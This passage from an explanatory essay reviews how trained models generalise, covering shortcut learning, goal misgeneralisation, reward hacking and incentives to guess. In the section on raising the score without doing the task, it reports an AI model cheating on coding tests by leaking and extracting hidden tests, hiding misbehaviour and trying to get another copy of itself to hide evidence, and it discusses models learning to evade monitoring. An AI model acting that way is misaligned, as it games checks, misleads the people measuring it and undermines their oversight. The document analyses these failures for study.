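$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of cases. If the training data contain none of the test combinations, $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss. So the theorem is consistent with a model failing on new combinations but does not imply that it will.

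Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They argue that a model doesn't need training examples of a whole task if it has learned the individual steps, because a chain of thought applies the same step predictor repeatedly. Their theorem limits the loss on the whole task to a multiple of the summed losses on the steps. In simple terms, if each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer goes wrong at most 9% of the time.

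The tests used strings of Greek letters and five operations, such as reversing the string or doubling each symbol. A pretrained model fine-tuned on three-step tasks with written steps solved 79% of nine-step tasks, while one trained to give only the answer solved 5%. In another test, one operation appeared in training only by itself, and the model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step tasks, depending on which operation it was.

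| | Zhao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch; pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion, fine-tuned | Pretrained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned |
| Tasks | Two operations on letter strings | Five operations on symbol strings; school mathematics |
| What counts as a shift | New operations or combinations, other string lengths or numbers of steps, corrupted prompts | Longer chains, new combinations of practised operations; in mathematics, other topics, numbers of steps and sizes of answer |
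| Accuracy under shift | 0.01% on the missing pair | 67% to 87% on new nine-step combinations; within 3 points of normal training in mathematics |

The mathematics result is the weaker evidence for transfer. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, complexity or size of answer, and tested them on GSM8K. The choice of problems had little effect on the results. But all the problems came from MetaMathQA, a collection so close to GSM8K that Liang and colleagues call the shift "within-family". One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, could already solve 64% of GSM8K before this training, so school mathematics was not new to it.

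Their string tasks are better evidence, and they also show a limit. The model trained on three-step tasks solved 99.3% of new three-step tasks, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step. At that rate it would have solved 98% of nine-step tasks, but it solved 79%. The error rate per step was therefore higher in longer tasks, as Zhao and colleagues would expect.

The disagreement is more likely to come from the training data than from model size, since Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned models larger than those of Liang and colleagues. The models that composed well had practised many combinations, and each written step listed the current string and the operations still to come. When Liang and colleagues removed that record from the steps, average accuracy on seven-step tasks dropped from 85% to 68%. Zhao and colleagues trained on at most a few combinations,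 which did little to make the model learn the operations separately. Neither team tried the other's design, so this explanation remains a guess.

Transfer clearly depends on what the training data made the model practise, although "mirage" is too strong a word for chains of thought in general. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives another example, using puzzles in which a model must transform a grid of cells. Some small models trained on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells did well on new grids in that size range, but their accuracy collapsed on larger grids, even though the transformations were the same. The study warns that such failures do not prove a lack of abstract reasoning, because accuracy alone does not show how a model computed its answers.

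### New skills or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own attempts, so it might produce skills that the pretraining data did not cover. It might also only make the model use its existing skills more reliably. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing the model before and after training over many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

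$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve each of ten problems 30% of the time, while a trained model always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the trained model would solve 70% of the problems and the base model would solve 30% on average. With ten attempts per problem, the base model would solve an average of 97% at least once, while the trained model would still solve 70%.

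Yue and colleagues (2025) were among those who found this pattern in real models. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier studies attribute it to reinforcement learning, which they say concentrates the model on a few high-reward solution paths. If the base model can match the trained one given enough attempts, training seems to have made the model more reliable without teaching it new skills.

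That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. A base model that gets the right answer 1% of the time, perhaps by guessing a small whole number, has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. In long tasks, it is also hard to distinguish a new skill from a more reliable one. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 25% of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Training that raises the rate for each step to 90% may have taught the model no new steps, but for users, it can now solve a problem it could not solve before.

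*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tests whether such gains extend beyond the training distribution. Models trained on composed tasks, such as building a search tree from a list of numbers, beat the base model on every shifted distribution tested, though by uneven margins. This shows that the training carried over to inputs of a different structure. But because the comparison uses accuracy, greater reliability could also explain the improvement.

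Nguyen and colleagues traced the loss in pass@k to the training examples. They trained models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to follow a chain of variables to a target. The first step required a choice between two branches with no local clue to which was right, and the training solutions showed only the successful branch. As training went on, the success rate on a single attempt improved, but the success rate over many attempts (pass@k) rose and then fell. The models came to assign high probability to the branch they chose, whether or not it was right. When the same solutions ran backwards from the target, the models had no branch to choose, and pass@k stayed almost perfect.

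This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given solutions, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same contrast when they used reinforcement learning. In a test on GSM8K, half the training solutions were in ordinary language and half in computer code. Success over many attempts (pass@k) dropped sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each came with both. Making the model vary the first words of its answers recovered part of the loss without retraining, so Nguyen and colleagues describe the missing solutions as suppressed rather than forgotten. A fall in pass@k therefore shows that a model's answers have become less varied, but not whether training also taught it something new.

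### What broad training data leave uncovered

A supporter of larger training sets could accept these results and still argue that the problem is disappearing. If the data cover enough topics, formats and kinds of problem, few real requests will lie outside the distribution, and a model that learns only from nearby examples will almost always have some. Some gaps also take little data to fix, which supports this argument. Zhao and colleagues found that their models quickly learned an unseen combination once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Bhatia's model could presumably learn from a few thousand nearly solved boards.

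Such repairs require someone to know about the gap, and simply collecting more data adds examples of rare concepts slowly. A concept that appears in one of every 10 million captioned images has about 40 examples in a collection of 400 million. Getting 4,000 examples would take 40 billion images and, at 10 points per tenfold increase, would raise accuracy by 20 points. A second crawl of the web would mostly miss the same concepts, since Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in different collections were correlated at 0.63 to 0.97.

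If this reply is right, common cases will approach perfect scores first, and rare ones will follow but require more and more resources. The results of the rare-concept test partly fit this prediction. Among the more capable CLIP models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts, so the gap was closing. Progress can be faster when a rare case requires a general procedure but no rare fact, as o1-preview's results on acronyms showed. A model can't use a procedure to work out a snake's markings if they were missing from its training data, though it could look them up.

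An average score does not show which rare cases a system still gets wrong, because a random test may not include them. Bhatia's 3,000 random test boards, for example, had about a one in a thousand chance of including even one board within 20 moves of the solution.

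## When a wrong rule fits the training data

A network can learn the wrong rule if that rule predicts the training labels just as well as the right one, even when the training data has plenty of examples of everything the network will meet. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use.

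Overfitting differs from shortcut learning in that a held-out test can detect it. An overfitted network has learned accidents of its training examples, such as a speck of dust on one X-ray, so it does badly on new examples even when they come from the same distribution. A network that relies on a shortcut passes the test, because the pattern it uses is as common in the held-out examples as in the training examples. Similarly, a pupil who memorises the answers to last year's multiple-choice exam will fail this year's, but if the teacher tends to make the correct option the longest, a pupil who always ticks the longest option will do well until someone else writes the exam. Geirhos and colleagues point to related problems in education and in research on animal behaviour, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones.

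### How a background rule beats a bird rule

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 500 pictures of each, and 95% of the birds appear against the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. A rule that uses only the background gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, while a rule that uses only the bird gets 900 right because some birds are small or blurred. Training lowers the average penalty, so it favours the background rule. That rule also appears better on a held-out test with the same mix of pictures, scoring 95% to the bird rule's 90%. But on pictures where the background doesn't match the bird, such as a duck on a lawn, the background rule scores 0% and the bird rule 90%.

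A real network can combine both cues, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the two cues' errors are independent, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the background's answer and 9 to 1 in favour of the bird's. When the cues conflict, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the background. The network that uses these cues to get the most correct answers on the training distribution would therefore call a clearly visible duck on a lawn a landbird, with a probability of 68%. It would get every duck on a lawn wrong, even though it had learned what ducks look like.

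In the pneumonia classifiers of Zech and colleagues, the hospital was the misleading cue, because pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital gives every patient at one hospital the same score, so it ranks patients no better than chance within Mount Sinai, within the NIH or in Indiana.

To find out how much this mattered, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data so that the two hospital systems had either equal pneumonia rates or rates that differed tenfold. The network trained on equal rates performed about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. The network trained on the tenfold difference did better at the training hospitals, but not in Indiana. The resampling changed only the pneumonia rates, so the extra accuracy most likely came from recognising the hospital. A buyer who compared the networks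 on new patients from the training hospitals would have preferred the one that relied more on this shortcut.

### Equal scores, different rules

If sharper pictures raised the bird rule's accuracy to 95%, both rules would fit the training data equally well. Incidental details, such as the random starting weights, could then determine which one a network learned. Two networks might both score 95% on the held-out test, but on new pictures where only half the backgrounds match, the network that used the background would score 50%, while the network that used the bird would still score 95%.

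D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other kinds of data. In one test, they trained several networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks' scores were similar on images from familiar types of camera but varied more on images from a type missing from the training data.

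The remedy depends on whether the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one or equally well. When the background rule scores 95% and the bird rule 90%, retraining will tend to produce the same shortcut. When the two rules tie, some of the retrained networks may learn the bird rule, and a developer could find them by testing each network on a small set of pictures of ducks on lawns. A developer who trains only one network will not discover that others would have behaved differently.

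### Shape and texture

Ordinary photographs can also fit more than one rule. Almost everything shaped like a cat in a photograph also has fur, so the label "cat" is consistent with using either the outline or the fur. Researchers separate these cues by making images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that people classified such images almost exclusively by shape. Among answers that matched either cue, networks trained on ImageNet chose texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design.

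Networks can also use pieces of an outline without using the whole. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, altered animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall arrangement of the parts but preserve the local features. People recognised fewer of the altered animals, but the networks did about as well as before, so they had apparently relied little on the arrangement.

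These results come from older networks, mostly convolutional ones. In September 2026, the journal *iScience* published a broader comparison of more than 200 networks of many designs, by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third version, many small copies of objects filled the image, which kept the inner details but destroyed the overall shape.

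The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on both images and text were more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when the global shape was disrupted or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that no model fully reproduced the way people recognise objects.

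"Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable description of a field of small crosses. The experiment therefore shows which cue dominates when two conflict, but not how often the networks fail on ordinary photographs or whether a preference for texture causes all of their trouble with shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports how five high-performing networks classified computer-generated images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the images had an outline but no shading, the networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in more than a third.

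People in the same study identified the shape in 87% of trials. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers told people which cue to use but measured the probability that each network gave to both shape and texture. Even so, the networks' shape and texture answers together accounted for only 61% of trials, well below the human score for shape alone.

Some recent networks do match people on other tests. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* found that vision transformers, which compare patches from across the image, matched or exceeded human accuracy, as did CoCa, a model trained on images with captions. This is compatible with the *iScience* result, because a network can be very accurate when shape, texture and surroundings all point to the same answer and still fail when only the shape is left.

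Whether reliance on texture counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where people use the network. Texture may work well for sorting clear product photographs. Kato, He and colleagues worry about uses such as self-driving cars and visual prostheses, where fog, dusk or an obstruction can hide surface detail. The worry is plausible, but their experiments used edited pictures, so they do not measure how often such a system would fail on a foggy road.

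### Accuracy in the worst group

An average score hides a shortcut when the exceptions are rare. One way to expose it is to divide the test pictures into groups and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy. In the bird example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups:

| Group | Pictures | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
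| Waterbird, land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird, land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird, water | 25 | 0% | 90% |

The background rule has the better average, 95% against 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Developers can also train for the worst group directly. If $R_g(f)$ is the average loss of network $f$ on group $g$, they look for weights that achieve

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

Group DRO, the method that helped the worst-served group in Koh and colleagues' toxic-comment test, does this by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. If each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times, for example, the mismatched pictures weigh as much as the matched ones, and the background rule scores only 50%. The bird rule still scores 90%, so training now favours it.

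The method needs a group label for every training picture, so someone has to record the background as well as the bird, and they must already suspect that the background matters. Hospitals usually know where an X-ray was taken, but may not have recorded which scanner or image settings the technician used. An explanation of the network's outputs might reveal an unsuspected shortcut, if the explanation is faithful.

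Because there are only 50 exceptions, a flexible network can memorise them and use the background for everything else. Its training loss is then low in all four groups, so the extra weight has almost no effect, and the network still fails on new pictures of ducks on lawns. Accuracy is also hard to measure with so few pictures, since each mistake in a test group of 25 changes it by four percentage points.

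### Whether more data can remove a shortcut

A developer without group labels might simply collect more pictures in the same way as before. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that this may not work for language models that earn a reward only for a correct final answer. They present theorems about a shortcut feature $S$, such as a telltale phrase in a mathematics problem, and the reasoning $C$ that the problem really requires. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

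- On the training distribution, anyone who knows $S$ learns nothing more about the reward from $C$.
- $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$.

Under these assumptions, a model can earn a near-maximal reward by using only the shortcut, and Chen and colleagues argue that training is biased towards such models because they take less effort to find. A second theorem then gives a lower limit on the error in new conditions:

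$$R_{\text{new}} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of problems for which the shortcut still gives the right answer, and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss on the others. For the background rule on pictures where half the backgrounds match, $\eta$ is 0.5. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, $\delta$ is 1, so the error is at least 50%. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so adding more pictures to the training set would not lower it.

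The proof of this limit assumes a model that uses only the shortcut. It is almost obvious that such a model will fail wherever the shortcut does. The theorem does not establish whether more data would have produced a different model, which is what a developer wants to know.

In the bird example, more data of the same kind could remove the shortcut. The theorem's first assumption doesn't hold there, because in 5% of the training pictures the bird gives the right answer and the background gives the wrong one. Suppose a hundred times as many pictures, with the same 95% match, raised the accuracy of the bird rule from 90% to 97%. The bird would then predict the label better than the background even on the training distribution. Training would favour the bird rule, and accuracy on ducks on lawns would rise from 0% to 97%. If every training picture had a matching background, however, no number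 of pictures would show which rule was right. The network might still learn to use the bird, but the labels wouldn't favour that rule over the background.

Chen and colleagues also experimented with three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 472 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and had another model rewrite each one with an altered rule, for example that addition comes before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models rewarded in training for the final answer only and for models rewarded for each step.

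| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Models rewarded only for the final answer often restated the new rule correctly in their chain of thought and then calculated by the old one. Rewarding each step helped a great deal. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a shortcut skips to the answer, so it cannot supply valid intermediate steps. Rewarding steps requires a reliable way to check them, which they acknowledge is expensive and difficult in fields where people disagree about what a correct step is. They also do not describe the training problems, so the models rewarded for each step may have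 had practice with altered rules.

The "shortcut" in this experiment is ordinary arithmetic, which is correct almost everywhere, so a model that falls back on it is failing to follow an unusual instruction rather than relying on a coincidence in its training data. Chen and colleagues also take the wider gap between standard and altered problems for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the smaller one as a sign that scale alone does not help. But the larger model did better on both sets, and each model kept about 55% of its standard accuracy when the rules changed. The results are evidence for rewarding the steps, but Chen and colleagues did not test models above 8 billion parameters or vary the amount of training data, so the claim about more data remains untested.

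## What a fixed training objective does in new situations

Chen and colleagues rewarded some of their models only for a correct final answer. That reward is an example of a training objective, the score that training pushes a system to improve. Developers set the objective before anyone uses the system, and it is nearly always a proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what people want. When circumstances change, a system can score well on the proxy without doing what people want, but the objective stays the same until a person rewrites it.

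Suppose a hospital trains a language model to draft X-ray reports and rewards it whenever a radiologist signs a draft without changes. While radiologists have ten minutes for each report, a signature is decent evidence that the report is right. If a staff shortage leaves them two minutes, they will sign more reports that contain mistakes. Further training would then push the model towards drafts that merely look finished, because those would earn the reward more often. If the developers have frozen the weights, the model keeps the habits it learned from earlier rewards, whether or not they suit the new conditions.

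A system trained on a fixed objective may raise its score without doing the intended task. It may stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. It may also learn to guess because mistakes don't lower its score.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Researchers call it reward gaming, or reward hacking, when a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose a coding model earns 1 when its program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 otherwise. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a program that finds the expected outputs and prints them passes 90% of the time. If a checker spots the trick with probability $d$ and then withholds the reward, gaming earns more on average as long as

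$$0.9\,(1-d) > 0.4$$

The checker therefore has to catch at least 56% of cases for honest work to earn more reward. On a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 10% of the time, it has to catch 89%. A check that was good enough for easy training tasks may be too weak for difficult ones.

METR (2026), which measures AI systems' abilities, encountered gaming in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the success rates to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

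METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same harness, and the result depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

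| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A model that succeeds honestly in three of ten attempts at a task, fails honestly in three and cheats in four has a success rate of 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The lowest figure fairly measures how often the model does the task as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated. Excluding the cheats assumes that, without cheating, those attempts would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. For several of the most informative long tasks, METR had no attempts without cheating,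 which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard the result from any of the three counting methods as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model it tested was not far ahead of its rivals.

The report does not establish where the habit came from. METR tested a finished model, which received no training reward for its answers during the tests. Earlier training on tasks with exploitable checks is a plausible source, but METR would need access to the training runs to confirm it. A nondisclosure agreement also required OpenAI to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

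### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also fail when its developers chose the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a network to play from the game's pixels. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned points, so the reward matched the intended goal exactly.

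Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a wide variety of software-generated game levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When they placed the coin at random in new levels, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without going for the coin. During training, "move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The same ambiguity leads to some shortcuts, but here the wrong rule governs a whole course of action.

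Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike an agent that games its reward, an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward it was trained to earn. It also differs from an incompetent agent because it remains skilled in new levels, where an agent that had merely memorised a sequence of moves would get stuck or die. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could be more dangerous, because it can use its skills to cause harm. In CoinRun the agent only missed a coin, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how harmful it would be elsewhere.

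The agent might have learned to head for the wall instead of simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a critic, a component that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The agent had therefore learned to move right and the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, although the reward was for reaching the coin.

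Calling any of this a goal may sound like a figure of speech, but Langosco and colleagues give the word a testable meaning. They calculate how probable a sequence of moves $\tau$ is for a system that maximises some reward, averaged over many candidate rewards, and compare this with its probability under an unoptimised rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

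on average, although the intended reward is low. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the behaviour itself.

More varied training often prevents the failure. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese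 could appear, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

CoinRun agents are small networks that play one game. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models with a comparable weakness. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters responding to multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared in two versions, identical except that one was labelled "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model began about half its answers as Alice and half as Bob.

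Reinforcement learning then trained the model on A questions only, rewarding each correct answer. The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, but its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. Training on B instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A. The pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

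A simple equation accounts for this. If the model is a fixed mixture of characters and training can only change their shares, then the adjustable number $\eta_i$ that sets the share $w_i$ of character $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

$r_i$ is that character's average reward on the training questions, and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the whole mixture. Alice's share grows because she earns more than the average on A questions, and Bob's shrinks because he earns nothing. The equation has no term for behaviour on B questions.

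In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and fine-tuned the model to imitate three characters. Each character answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions restored accuracy for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who regularly retrained such a model on recent tasks would see good results each time, but the model would still refuse tasks from the following year.

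Barzdukas and colleagues caution that their construction may not resemble "natural" generalisation failures. They put the refusals into the model themselves and used explicit labels that real tasks lack. None of the three characters in the year experiment answered 2027 questions, so choosing among them could not have produced a model that did. The experiments show that a model's training score can rise while the model fails completely on the same questions under another label, but they do not show how often ordinary training leads to anything similar.

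### Scores that favour guessing

A language model answers a factual question correctly with some probability $p$. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Answering therefore earns $p$ points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

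Now suppose a wrong answer costs $c$ points. The expected score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$, which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, the examiner sets

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this rule for language model tests and want the threshold written into the instructions for each question. (Their preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

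Kalai and colleagues use the argument to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Some errors arise in pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers' theorem implies that a pretrained model whose probabilities match the data reasonably well will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compete on tests that rarely reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

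The derivation is sound for a test-taker who wants the highest score. It does not prove that real models guess for this reason, because training does not usually use public test scores as the reward. Kalai and colleagues must assume that developers choose training methods that do well on such tests. This assumption is plausible, and a version of the argument passed peer review at *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for errors.

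A test that penalises errors shows how much models still guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) contains 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a correct one gains, and answering raises the expected score only when a model's chance of being right is above 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, the score for refusing every question. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the rest, which gives a score of about −10.

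By August 2026 the best score had risen to 43, for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, attributed this record to the model's accuracy, not to a low rate of hallucination. Claude Fable 5 answered far more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it was also more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. The published figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 63% of the questions it did not get right, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

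The latest version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores tend to be lower. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%, so it must have given wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. Together with its score, this implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. The order of the two models therefore depends on the cost of an error:

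| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

The last row applies a heavier penalty to the same answers. The models might have abstained more if they had been told about the penalty in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the top score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. But most of the points Carbon missed were for questions it declined to answer, and a user can look up those answers.

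A model can achieve a low rate of wrong answers by rarely answering. The lowest rate in August, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably abstained on almost everything. Carbon's result is more impressive because it combines few errors with many correct answers. It also shows that guessing is not inevitable in language models, though Google has not shown which part of Carbon's training made the difference.

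Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to change, not just specialised tests, and this has begun to happen. Raschka reports that Artificial Analysis's general index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding wrong answers.

### Whether instructions and better rewards make the goal flexible

Defenders of current language models could object that a fixed training objective no longer gives a model a fixed goal. Developers combine many rewards, including human judgements of whether an answer followed the user's instructions. A user can then write "do not exploit the tests" or "answer only if you are sure", and the model will behave differently without any change to its weights. On this view, the objective is fixed only in that it always favours doing what the user asks.

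Results on factual questions support this only in part. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident and explained that abstaining was better than being wrong. When GPT-5 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time instead of abstaining. For the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figure was 26%. Both models received the same instruction, so the difference must come from the models and their training. Jackson and colleagues did not run the test without the instruction, and GPT-5 might have guessed even more in that case.

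METR's findings are similar. It believes that prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, which fits the objection. But its definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, so a written rule is not always enough to prevent it. METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that in one kind of incident at OpenAI the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

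An instruction changes the model's input, but training determines how the model responds to it. Training will have favoured following an instruction if graders could tell whether the model had done so. Otherwise, it may have favoured answers that only appear to comply. To measure whether a model follows instructions about guessing, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating different confidence thresholds and checking whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. A model that passed would have a flexible goal in this respect, even though its weights and training objective were fixed.

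Better rewards and more varied tasks also work, as the randomly placed coins in CoinRun showed, but Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary. Developers who don't know what their system has learned to pursue may not know what to change. They can penalise the exploits they find, but training then also favours exploits that are harder to find. METR considers it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring picked up incidents. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

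## How a trained system can still adapt

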